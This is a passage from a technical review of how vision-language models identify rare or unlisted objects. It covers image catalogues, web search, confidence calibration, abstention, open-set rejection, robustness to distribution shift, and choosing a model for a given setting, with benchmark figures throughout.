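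### Looking the object up

Training takes time, and a shop may need to recognise a new product on the day it arrives. An image catalogue makes this possible. It stores reference pictures of each item, which an encoder has already turned into vectors. When a new photograph with vector $h$ comes in, the system scores each item $e$ by its reference picture with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph:

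$$S(e) = \max_i \cos(h, v_{e,i})$$

Here $v_{e,i}$ is the vector of the item's $i$-th picture, and the system answers with the highest-scoring item. *WikiCLIP* (Ning, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to match photographs against two million Wikipedia entries. Its vectors combine each entry's picture and text.

To add a product, the shop runs a picture of it through the encoder and stores the resulting vector with the product's name. This doesn't change the encoder or the other items' scores, because each score depends only on the photograph and that item's own pictures. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026), a paper on outlining objects in pictures, describes adding new classes to a growing set of examples without losing old ones.

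Adding a new entry can still cause errors on an old one. Suppose a photograph of Coca-Cola scores 0.81 against the Coca-Cola entry. If the shop then adds an entry for the local bottler's cola, and the same photograph scores 0.82 against it, the system will misname a product it used to identify correctly.

Ning and colleagues tested WikiCLIP on things that were not in its own training data. It named 28.5% of them correctly, compared with 25.1% for the best earlier system. It took 14 milliseconds per picture, compared with 1,569 for a leading generative model. Its underlying CLIP encoder may have been trained on some of the things in the test.

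#### When the nearest entry is wrong

WikiCLIP always answers with the nearest entry, even when that entry is wrong. *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead retrieves the 16 most similar species, with four pictures of each. A VLM then compares them with the photograph and either chooses one species or rejects all 16.

On 10,000 species, the nearest entry was right for 34.6% of pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse, at 24.9%, when it chose from the shortlist without special training, but it reached 60.1% after training on such comparisons. It can't name the right species if the shortlist lacks it, but lengthening the shortlist to 32 entries raised accuracy only to 61.6%.

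The researchers then replaced the catalogue with others, without retraining the VLM. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The 72-billion-parameter model had no catalogue, so it relied on what it had learned in training.

| Pictures | 72B model, no catalogue | Nearest entry | 7B model with catalogue | Same 7B model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 | 93.0 |
| Aircraft | 4.2 | 58.6 | 27.6 | 67.4 |
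| Flowers | 48.4 | 97.2 | 40.6 | 99.2 |
| Food | 49.6 | 91.0 | 28.9 | 90.0 |

For cars, flowers and food, taking the nearest catalogue entry gives most or all of the benefit. Adding a language model doesn't always help, since an untrained VLM made every result worse than taking the nearest entry. The first column may understate what the larger model knows, because the car names include the year, as in "Audi S6 Sedan 2011".

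The system is much less reliable when the right entry is missing from the catalogue. Wang, Lei and colleagues tested it on objects that were not among its 10,000 species. It correctly reported no match for over 95% of pictures of cars, aircraft and food, but for only 49.4% of flowers, 42.9% of dogs and 15.6% of butterflies, so it gave most of the unlisted butterflies the name of a listed species. Results for a new biscuit would probably be closer to those for butterflies than to those for cars, because a grocery catalogue contains many similar packets.

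#### The same question with and without lookup

DeepTaxon compares models of different sizes. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of lookup more directly, with about 6,500 questions about pictures, mostly taken with smart glasses. A typical question is what a sofa costs on Amazon. GPT-5 mini answered 37% correctly from memory, and simple systems that searched a picture collection and web pages raised this to 50%.

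The search was weakest at recognizing the object. The collection included 93% of the objects in the questions, but searching with the whole photograph found the right one only 52% of the time. Cropping the photograph to the object raised this to 58%. Text searches found pages with the necessary facts for about 89% of the questions. Better search did not remove false answers. The best commercial system in the test, based on GPT-5, was right 63% of the time and gave a false answer 31% of the time.

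Newer tests let models search repeatedly, and the gains are larger. In *VistaHop* (2026), average accuracy rose from 8.8% without tools to 22.0% with search and cropping. The system in *ModalSearcher* (2026) averaged 49.4% on four tests with its tools and 14.4% without them. On a *VisSearch-Bench* (2026) task that involves telling similar candidates apart, every model that answered without searching scored zero. These tests deliberately use questions that need several steps of research, so the figures overstate how much a search would help someone who only wants a product's name.

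How the model searches also matters. If a VLM mistakes the local cola for Coca-Cola and searches for "Coca-Cola", the results will describe Coca-Cola and seem to confirm the mistake. Searching with the photograph avoids this. In ModalSearcher, removing picture search but keeping text search lowered accuracy by about 12 points on each of two tests.

### Comparing the remedies

These remedies need different amounts of advance knowledge. The table compares them on this, on how they affect common classes, and on whether they can name an object that isn't on any list.

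| Remedy | Must someone know the rare class in advance? | Accuracy on common classes | Can it name an unlisted object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent synonyms | Yes, its name | Up 2.1 points on average | No |
| Retrieved pictures | Yes, its name | Up 6.8 points on average | No |
| Class embeddings and hints | Yes, with labelled pictures | Mostly up, with some losses | Untested |
| TARS | Yes, with labelled pictures | At most 1.1 points below plain GRPO | Untested |
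| Image catalogue | Yes, with at least one picture | Can fall if a new entry resembles an old one | No, but it may report that nothing matches |
| Web search | No | Not reported separately | Yes, if it is online |

Scores on a few common things fell, which the averages don't show. With class embeddings, the larger LLaVA's score on traffic lights fell from 58.8 to 53.1. Park and colleagues' retrained models also lost up to 2.0 points on a general test of picture understanding. Fine-tuning caused that drop, since TARS did not lower the scores further.

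Class embeddings could even make errors on unlisted objects more likely. The hints always name three known classes, so a driving system that met an object outside its list would get three wrong suggestions. Hu and colleagues found that LLaVA tends to follow such hints. TARS lets the model write any name, but it rewards only names in the training set, so it doesn't encourage the model to learn others.

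For a shop, an image catalogue is usually the most practical choice, because the shop knows what it sells and can photograph each new item. A blind person with an unfamiliar packet has no such catalogue, and web search works only if somebody has put the product online. If a local producer hasn't done so, the name on the label may be the only source left.

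## Can a model tell when it does not know an object?

When neither the label nor a catalogue identifies an object, a model can still avoid giving a false name. Shown an unfamiliar bottle of chilli sauce, it might name a brand but add that it is only 30% sure. It might decline to name the bottle (abstention). Or it might give a more general name, such as "a bottle of sauce", which is less useful but true. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

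### Stating an honest confidence

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, then compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

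Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$.

Suppose a model names 100 products. It states 95% confidence for 80 of them and gets 48 of those right, or 60%. It states 50% confidence for the other 20 and gets 8 right, or 40%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 35 and 10 points, so the ECE is $0.8 \times 35 + 0.2 \times 10 = 30$ points.

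A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model is right 56% of the time, so if it stated 56% confidence for every product, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. *WorldVQA*, the naming test without readable text, therefore also reports a slope, ideally 1, that measures how much accuracy rises as stated confidence rises.

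The researchers asked five models for a best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

| Model | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3% | 0.396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0% | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, reasoning version | 64.8% | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 69.0% | 0.252 |

All five models were badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence in over 85% of cases, although it named fewer than half the objects correctly in the main test. Only GPT-5.1 made substantial use of low confidence scores. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was still higher than Kimi's, largely because it named fewer objects correctly. A model can lower its ECE by naming more objects correctly or by stating lower confidence.

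The difficulty of the test also inflates these calibration errors. A model that always states 90% confidence would have an ECE of about 8 points on common objects, if it names 82% of them correctly, and 66 points on rare ones, if it names 24% correctly. But a well-calibrated model would lower its confidence on rare objects, and the slopes show that these models lowered theirs far too little. Moonshot's researchers suspect that training data contain few examples of uncertainty and that later training favours assertive answers.

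### Why a score can favour guessing

In the main *WorldVQA* test, GPT-5.1 declined to answer 16.3% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 0.6%. GPT-5.1 was right on 29.3% of the questions it answered, compared with 47.7% for Gemini, although Moonshot's researchers took GPT-5.1's refusals as a sign that it answers only when certain.

The benchmark's F-score, explained earlier, gives little credit for declining. If a model attempts $T$ of $N$ questions and gets $R$ right, the score simplifies to

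$$F = \frac{2R}{N+T}$$

One more attempt adds 1 to $T$ and, on average, adds $p$ to $R$, where $p$ is the probability that the guess is right. This raises the score whenever $p$ is greater than $R/(N+T)$, which is half the current F-score. GPT-5.1 had an F-score of 26.7%, so any guess with more than about a 13% chance of being right would have raised its score on average, even though most such guesses would be wrong.

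If a score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Under that rule, GPT-5.1 would get −34.7 points per 100 questions and GPT-5.2 would get −38.6, which reverses their order. Gemini 3 Pro would get −4.6, slightly worse than a model that declined every question, which would get 0.

*WorldVQA* also marks a wrong guess as wrong when the model hedges, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's B." It marks a name that is true but too general as wrong too.

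### Newer models still seldom decline

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen tested in September 2026 whether models decline to answer without being prompted to. They used 300 questions about ordinary photographs, half of which can't be answered from the picture, usually because the relevant detail is too small or hidden. They first asked each question directly, then asked separately whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image.

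| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when asked directly | Unanswerable questions recognised when asked outright | Answerable questions recognised when asked outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

A developer could therefore have GPT-5.4-mini check whether a photograph is good enough before answering. The same check would make Claude Haiku 4.5 reject most of the questions it could have answered. Both are small models, so their makers' strongest models may behave differently.

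The models did somewhat better on questions about text and symbols. Gemini declined to answer 48% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 8% of the unanswerable counting questions. However, there were only 21 unanswerable text questions.

He and Chen also examined the internal vectors of two older Qwen models just before the models answered. A single direction in these vectors separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, yet the models answered nearly all of the questions. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found the same mismatch with videos in which one small change makes the outcome impossible to determine. The 16 VLMs they tested seldom declined to answer unless prompted to, and detected an impossibility in the text about four times as readily as missing visual evidence.

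Letting a model answer "unknown" doesn't always help. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), five open models had that option, but none chose it when the researchers removed the picture. When the picture was covered in heavy noise, two of the five chose it about 80% of the time and the others almost never did. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports a related problem with spatial questions. No model both abstained in more than 55% of the cases that called for it and was right to abstain more than 55% of the times it did so.

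#### Training models to abstain

Rep2Act, He and Chen's remedy, trains a model to begin its output with one letter that marks the question as answerable or unanswerable. With this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly chose whether to answer or decline 88.7% of the time, up from 59.3%. The trained 3-billion-parameter version declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but also declined 13% of those it should have answered.

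Other work tries to correct the confidence that a model states. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) adjusts it after training by combining the stated confidence with the model's token probabilities. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidences for what it sees and for its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean. The separate scores could show whether a doubtful answer comes from a doubtful identification, but the combined score can be too high. If the model gives 40% for seeing and 95% for reasoning, the combined score is 56%, even though an answer that depends entirely on identifying the object can hardly be more reliable than the identification.

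#### Does this apply to rare objects?

A model may fail to identify a biscuit because the label is blurred or because it hasn't learned the brand. In the second case, a sharp photograph contains enough evidence for anyone who knows the brand, so the model has to detect a gap in its own knowledge rather than in the picture. Under 2% of He and Chen's unanswerable questions needed outside knowledge, so their internal signal may detect when a packet is cropped but miss when the product is unfamiliar to the model.

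*WorldVQA*'s confidence test covered rare objects, but it dates from January 2026. Later studies instead measured how often models decline to answer, and found that they still tend to answer even when they don't know the object. Those studies don't show whether newer models state more accurate confidence in the names they give.

### Abstaining when a package gives too little evidence

A system can also use fixed rules to decide when to abstain, without relying on the model's own confidence. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (Nagayi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to decide which South African foods would need a health warning under draft regulations. The system finds the nutrition table, ingredient list and product name in photographs of the package, reads them with OCR, and applies fixed rules. For example,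 a solid food needs a sugar warning if it has added sugar and more than 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams. If a required value is missing or two readings conflict, the system gives no verdict.

The researchers checked 65 products by hand and established the right verdict for 60. The system gave a verdict on 31 of those 60 (51.7%), and 30 of the 31 were right (96.8%). The researchers then had Qwen3-VL 8B reread the unresolved parts of the labels and applied the same rules again. This raised the number of verdicts to 39 (65.0%), of which 38 were right (97.4%).

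The coverage figures are probably too high for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many products that the system could already decide. The system gave verdicts on 18.8% of the full collection of 442 products without the VLM and 40.0% with it.

The VLM's readings were much less reliable than the verdicts. Only 47 of its 61 usable nutrition readings were correct. It read the sugar content of a packet of split peas as 0.7 grams instead of 2.7, which did not affect the verdict because both values are far below the limit. Naming a product leaves less room for error, since one misread word can turn one flavour into another. A similar system for naming products would need a strict rule, such as accepting a name only if the brand and variety are both legible and match the same catalogue entry.

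### Objects that are not on the list

To know when to abstain, a system with a fixed list of names must detect when the right name is missing, a task called open-set recognition. This is hard for contrastive models because, as the cola example showed, softmax measures only how well each listed name fits compared with the others.

Miller and colleagues measured how well a confidence cutoff works by running models on ImageNet pictures with and without the correct name on the list. When they set the cutoff low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, between 42% and 54% of the accepted answers were wrong because the correct name was missing, even with the best confidence score for each model. With CLIP's softmax score, this cutoff accepted answers for about 69% of the pictures whose names were missing. When they set the cutoff high enough that 95% of accepted answers were correct, it rejected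 at least 88% of each model's correct answers.

They also added random strings such as "braxl" to the list as decoys and rejected any picture whose best match was a decoy. With 2,500 decoys, the model ImageBind made 54% fewer forced errors, but its accuracy on listed objects fell from 76.8% to 68.4%.

Stronger image features help a model reject unknown objects in some cases but not others. *Open Horizons* (2025) reports that CLIP's features rejected unknown classes better than those of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, two networks of a different design, though CLIP's still accepted 38% of unknowns at a cutoff that kept 95% of known objects. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found a case where stronger features made rejection worse. They trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and tested them on 50 others. Among the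 unknown aircraft that received at least 90% confidence, a cutoff accepted 48% with an older network's features and 87% with those of DINOv2, a stronger model. The stronger features made the classifier more accurate on known aircraft but also more confident on unknown ones.

Their alternative accepts a name only if the picture is close enough to that class's training pictures and fits the training data as a whole. This cut the 87% to 7%, but the system rejected 70% of the aircraft on its list, compared with 48% for the plain cutoff. The method also needs training pictures of every class, which are scarce for rare products.

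#### Comparing the two best matches

The same problem arises with a picture catalogue. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, tested this with 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze dwarves in the Polish city of Wrocław, many of which belong to series in a single style. To make a statue unknown, he removed all its other photographs from the catalogue. The table gives the share of unknown statues that each model accepted at the cutoff where it accepted 90% of the known ones.

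| Model | Cutoff on the best match | Cutoff on the gap between the two best |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.4% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| DINOv2 | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| DINOv3 | 21.6% | 7.7% |

The gap works better because a known statue usually matches one entry much more closely than the rest, while an unknown one tends to resemble several about equally. The figures somewhat overstate performance, because the same photographer often took both the query and the catalogue pictures.

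The gap between the top two scores could also mislead a shop. An unlisted cola may look far more like Coca-Cola than like anything else in the catalogue, so the gap is wide even though the answer is wrong. The gap may be narrow for a correct answer if the catalogue also lists a nearly identical flavour.

### Falling back on a general name

When two flavours look almost the same, a system can still give the name they share. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, arrange class names in a tree and give each general name the sum of the probabilities of the specific names under it. The system starts at the most likely specific name and moves up to more general names until the probability reaches a cutoff.

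Suppose a classifier gives one brand of chilli sauce 40%, a second brand of chilli sauce 30%, a soy sauce 20% and a vinegar 10%. With a cutoff of 85%, a system that can only accept or reject the first brand would give no answer. A system that can also use broader categories would reject "chilli sauce" at 70% but could answer "sauce" at 90%.

One ImageNet classifier was wrong 13% of the time when it always gave a specific name. With a cutoff of 77%, it was wrong 4% of the time and its answers kept 80% of the information, where an exact name counts as 100% and a name that covers everything counts as 0%. Across 1,115 classifiers, climbing to a broader name improved the balance between errors and information by about 15% on average compared with simply declining to answer, and it also improved calibration.

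The method depends on softmax spreading probability over similar names. If softmax gives Coca-Cola 98%, the system never moves to a broader name, even when the bottle is a local brand missing from the list. Goren and colleagues therefore first use labelled pictures to rescale the scores so that confidence matches accuracy better. In this example, shrinking the scores would lower Coca-Cola to 50%, and the system would answer "soft drink", which is also true of the local brand.

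#### General answers from generative models

Generative VLMs often give general names without any such rule. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* reports how Qwen2.5-VL-7B named cars and aircraft before and after attempts to make its answers more specific. The figures are percentages of answers.

| Version | Exact name | Slightly too general | Very general | Declined | Wrong |
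|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 12.8 | 74.5 | 0.6 | 8.1 |
| Told to be specific | 12.8 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 1.3 | 11.0 |
| Rewarded only for exact names | 25.9 | 53.9 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| SpeciaRL | 26.2 | 54.2 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 14.5 |

SpeciaRL, the paper's method, has the model name the object in each training picture ten times and rewards a general name only if none of the ten answers is both correct and more specific. This training led to fewer wrong names than rewarding only exact names did, but more than the original model gave. On flowers, food and pets, the trained model gave many more exact names with no increase in errors.

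A general answer does not reliably show that the model lacks the specific name. When the researchers ran the original model 64 times on each car or aircraft and kept the best answer, the share of very general answers fell from 74.5% to 24.6%. Some of the better answers were probably lucky guesses, but the model also seems to default to "car" when it could give a more specific answer. SpeciaRL reduces this tendency, but it also reduces the model's refusals, which were already few.

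## What do these errors say about reliability when conditions change?

A VLM's output seldom shows when it can't identify an object, so developers depend on test scores to predict how often the model will misname things in use. A single average score is a poor guide if rare objects appear more often in use than in the test.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misnames 5% of common objects and 50% of rare ones. If $r$ is the share of pictures that show rare objects, the overall error in per cent is

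$$E(r) = 5(1-r) + 50r = 5 + 45r$$

The same model has an error rate of 5.9% on a test set with 2% rare objects and 18.5% in an imported food shop where 30% of the objects are rare.

The average test error also hides progress on rare objects. Halving the error on them to 25% would lower the test error only from 5.9% to 5.4%, but would lower the error in the shop from 18.5% to 11%. Measuring the error on rare objects separately doesn't help much if the test has few of them. A test of 1,000 pictures would include 20 of them, and if the model got 10 of those wrong, its true error rate on rare objects could be from about 30% to 70%.

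### When the error rates change too

The sum holds only if the mix of objects changes but the model's error on each group stays the same. That may not be true when a package is redesigned, because the product is as common as before but looks different. If redesigns raised the error on common objects from 5% to 15%, the error in the shop would be 25.5%. *OODBench* (2026) collects pictures of familiar kinds of objects that look unfamiliar, and reports that models often give confident wrong answers to them. Most benchmarks would miss this problem because, as *From Pixels to Prompts* points out, they use everyday photographs like those in the training data.

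VLMs also make more errors on poor photographs, as blind users' pictures of products showed, but it is hard to guess by eye which pictures will cause trouble. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open VLMs on questions about pictures distorted in 133 ways. On a set of general questions, making the pictures much darker lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 percentage points. A mild blur, like that of frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. Turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 adjustable distortions did at full strength.

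Most mild distortions lowered a model's score by no more than a point, but each model's worst distortion lowered it by 26 to 34 points. An average over all 133 distortions would therefore look reassuring despite these large drops. Some of the largest came from resampling, which software may do unnoticed when it resizes a photograph for the model. Saxena and colleagues did not test the naming of rare objects. The drops could be larger there, because a smaller change is enough to cause an error when a model scores the right name only slightly above a lookalike's.

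Text may also mislead a model more often in use than in the test, for example if the test shows single packages and the system has to work on crowded shelves. A model that handles other kinds of change well won't necessarily handle this increase in misleading text. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that versions of CLIP designed to be robust can be more vulnerable to naturally occurring difficult cases, which include misleading text.

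### Why did contrastive models seem robust?

For a time, contrastive models such as CLIP seemed to lose unusually little accuracy when conditions changed. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of pictures of the same classes, while CLIP lost about 6. CLIP also did well on sketches and on objects photographed from odd angles. This robustness might extend to a redesigned package if it came from the way CLIP learns, but if it came from the training pictures, it would help only with changes that those pictures cover.

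Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find the cause. A model that does better on ordinary pictures usually does better on unusual ones too, so they used a measure called effective robustness, which corrects for this:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\bigr)$$

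Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to classifiers trained on ImageNet. It gives the accuracy such a classifier would have on the shifted pictures if it were as accurate as model $f$ on ordinary ones.

To test whether captions make a model robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained CLIP models on the pictures paired with their captions, and classifiers on the same pictures paired with their class labels. The two kinds of model were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

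They also trained a model with almost no language. They first trained an image network on 15 million Flickr pictures without captions, then taught it class names from the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one of those names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the captions had added little.

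Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures and changes to the prompts didn't explain the robustness either. The amount of data didn't explain it, since earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is robust because its training data are diverse. Their experiments show that the choice of pictures matters, but they don't separate diversity from the other ways web pictures differ from ImageNet.

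#### Had CLIP already seen similar pictures?

Perhaps web collections contain pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%.

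The researchers combined about 200 million LAION pairs with ImageNet's training pictures. For each test sketch, they removed every LAION picture that resembled the sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did, which took out 8.3 million pictures in total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full set. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%, so CLIP kept an advantage of roughly 30 points. Close matches between training and test pictures therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

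A year later, several of the same researchers challenged that conclusion. Their earlier method removed a training picture of a dog if it closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but it left most other drawings in place. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), they trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures. They used it to estimate that at least 6.4% of the pictures left by the earlier method were renditions, and to build training sets of about 57 million pictures, with and without renditions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of CLIP models trained on these sets, measured on cleaned test sets.

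| Training pictures | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions, such as sketches, when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million photographs as with 57 million, which suggests that more photographs alone would not close the gap. The two studies are compatible because CLIP can recognize a particular sketch without having seen a near-copy of it, but only if it has seen many other sketches.

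#### Does a style carry over to other objects?

A model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might be able to recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles (*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, 2025).

A model trained almost entirely on photographs correctly named 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, to the training data raised this to 30.1%, which supports the view that diversity helps. Adding sketches of the tested classes gave 44.3%, so diversity did not fully replace training on such sketches.

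Adding sketches of other classes instead lowered accuracy slightly, to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut of labeling any sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

A similar shortcut could affect products. If the training data show famous brands in kitchens but a local cola only in studio pictures, a model might treat a kitchen as evidence for a famous brand. This is a guess, since the experiment used drawing styles and fairly small models.

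### Predicting which model a cue will mislead

A developer choosing between VLMs needs to know which one will make the fewest errors in a particular setting. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, October 2026) proposes a way to predict this without running the models in that setting. Most of its tests use yes/no questions such as "Is there a fork?" A cue is a feature, such as the surroundings or some text, that suggests an answer. For example, plates on a dining table are a cue that there is a fork, and this cue is misleading if there isn't one.

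Their score, SRA, estimates the error of model $f$ in a new setting as

$$\hat{E}_f = E_f + \sum_j R_{fj}\,\hat{d}_j$$

$E_f$ is the model's ordinary error, $R_{fj}$ is its cue reliance (the extra error it makes when cue $j$ suggests the wrong answer), and $\hat{d}_j$ is the estimated share of questions in the new setting on which that cue misleads. SRA selects the model with the lowest score. The sum for rare objects has the same form, with an ordinary error of 5%, a cue reliance of 45 points and $r$ as the share.

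#### Edited and control pictures

The researchers measured ordinary error with 200 labelled questions, half about objects that were present and half about absent ones. They edited 100 labelled photographs to measure cue reliance.

To test how much models rely on surroundings, researchers erased an object from a picture, left the things that usually appear with it, and asked each model whether the object was there. As a control, they also asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture, so that any editing flaws would affect both answers. If a model wrongly answered yes for 45% of the erased objects and 5% of the unrelated ones, its reliance would be the difference, 40 percentage points.

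To test whether models relied on text, researchers pasted a label naming an absent object onto a photograph and asked whether that object was there. The control label named an object that was in the photograph. In another version, they pasted on a sentence saying that a visible object was absent or, as a control, one saying that it was present.

#### Estimating how often a cue misleads

A separate detector estimates the share of misleading questions from unlabelled pictures of the new setting. For text, it is an OCR program. For surroundings, CLIP or an object detector looks for questions about objects that seem to be missing. The detector makes mistakes, so the basic method corrects the share of questions it flags, $q$:

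$$\hat{d} = \frac{q - \text{fpr}}{\text{sens} - \text{fpr}}$$

Here $\text{sens}$ is the share of misleading questions the detector flags, and $\text{fpr}$ is the share of other questions it flags by mistake. Measuring these rates requires labelled examples from the new setting.

The correction is sensitive to small errors when the detector is weak. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the detector flagged 37.7% of the misleading questions and 21.3% of the others. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, 0.164, so an error of one point in $q$ changes the estimate by about six points. In six COCO test sets where 80% of the questions were misleading, the estimates of that share ranged from 59% to 100%.

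#### Do the predictions hold?

A model's reliance on pasted labels predicted how much real handwritten notes would mislead it. The researchers measured how much the notes in SCAM's photographs increased each model's false "yes" answers. Across nine models not used to design the reliance score, the rank correlation between reliance and this increase was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.00), but nine is a small sample and six of the models share one architecture. Across all 30 models, the correlation was 0.76.

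A test of how much a model relies on text has to match the cue and task it is meant to predict. When the researchers measured reliance with sentences that denied an object, it correlated with the damage from stickers at −0.50. They also asked 40 models to name the objects in SCAM's photographs in their own words. Reliance measured this way correlated with the stickers' damage at 0.74, but had almost no correlation (−0.02) with reliance measured by yes/no questions. A shop therefore couldn't use the published yes/no figures to choose a model for naming products.

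For the main test of SRA, Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions before downloading new pictures from two collections, Objects365 and OpenImages. In eight test sets, 80% of the questions were about absent objects that the surroundings suggested. Of the 21 candidate models, InternVL3-14B had the lowest ordinary error, but it got 30.4% of these questions wrong. SRA selected Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which got 18.8% wrong.

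The researchers had predicted an improvement on COCO too, but the same two models were practically tied there, at 6.6% and 6.4%. A later analysis found that COCO's misleading questions were easy. On about 70% of them, all 21 candidates gave the right answer, compared with 31% on OpenImages. The SRA score, read as an error rate, averaged 35% on the new COCO pictures, while the models' actual error averaged under 8%. The score can help rank models, but it doesn't reliably predict how many errors they will make.

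The gain on the other two collections came from switching between one pair of models. A simple fixed rule, based on false "yes" answers in an older test called POPE, would also have picked Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But over 78 test sets with more varied conditions, that fixed choice had an average error 4.4 points above the best model's, compared with 2.2 points for SRA.

#### When two models change places

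The best model can depend on the setting, as an invented example shows. Model A has an ordinary error of 6% and a reliance on text of 40 points, while model B has an ordinary error of 12% and a reliance of 10 points. If text misleads on a share $d$ of the pictures, their errors in per cent are $6 + 40d$ and $12 + 10d$.

| Share of pictures with misleading text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
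| 20% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 26.0% | 17.0% |

The lines cross at $d = 6/30$, or 20%. Model A is better for single packages with their own labels, but Model B would be better on shelves where neighbouring labels are often misleading. A leaderboard based on clean pictures would always rank Model A first.

The researchers released *CueDial*, a benchmark of 32,621 yes/no questions with the stored answers of 40 models, to test selection methods under such conditions. It varies the share of misleading questions from none to half while keeping the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers equal. A method that picks the most confident model can do very badly, since misled models are often overconfident. When pasted text denied that a visible object was there, some such methods chose models whose error was over 40 points higher than the best model's. SRA stayed within 3 points of the best model on those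 questions, but on the handwritten stickers it did no better than choosing by ordinary error.

#### Limits of the method

All 40 models are open, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models. The new pictures from Objects365 and OpenImages each covered fewer than 30 kinds of everyday object. The study therefore shows how to measure cue reliance, but not how large it is for rare objects.

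SRA also needs labelled examples to calibrate the detector: 650 on each of the two new collections and 1,200 on COCO. A developer with that many labelled pictures could instead test the candidate models on them directly. On OpenImages and Objects365, choosing a model by its error on 650 labelled test questions came within 0.4 points of SRA, and on COCO, choosing with only 100 labelled questions beat SRA. SRA makes more sense when one set of labels can serve many settings in which cues mislead to different degrees.

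### What to measure before deployment

An evaluator should start with a random sample of pictures from the place where people will use the system, to see how often rare objects, hidden labels and misleading text occur there. The sample may contain too few rare objects to measure the error rate on them, so the evaluator should add more. With 100 pictures of rare objects, an error rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The evaluator can then weight the results by how common each group was in the random sample.

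If a model's training data are public, evaluators can measure how rare an object is by counting the captions that mention it, as Parashar and colleagues did. For commercial models, they need a rough substitute, such as how often a product's name appears on the web or whether the product is newer than the model.

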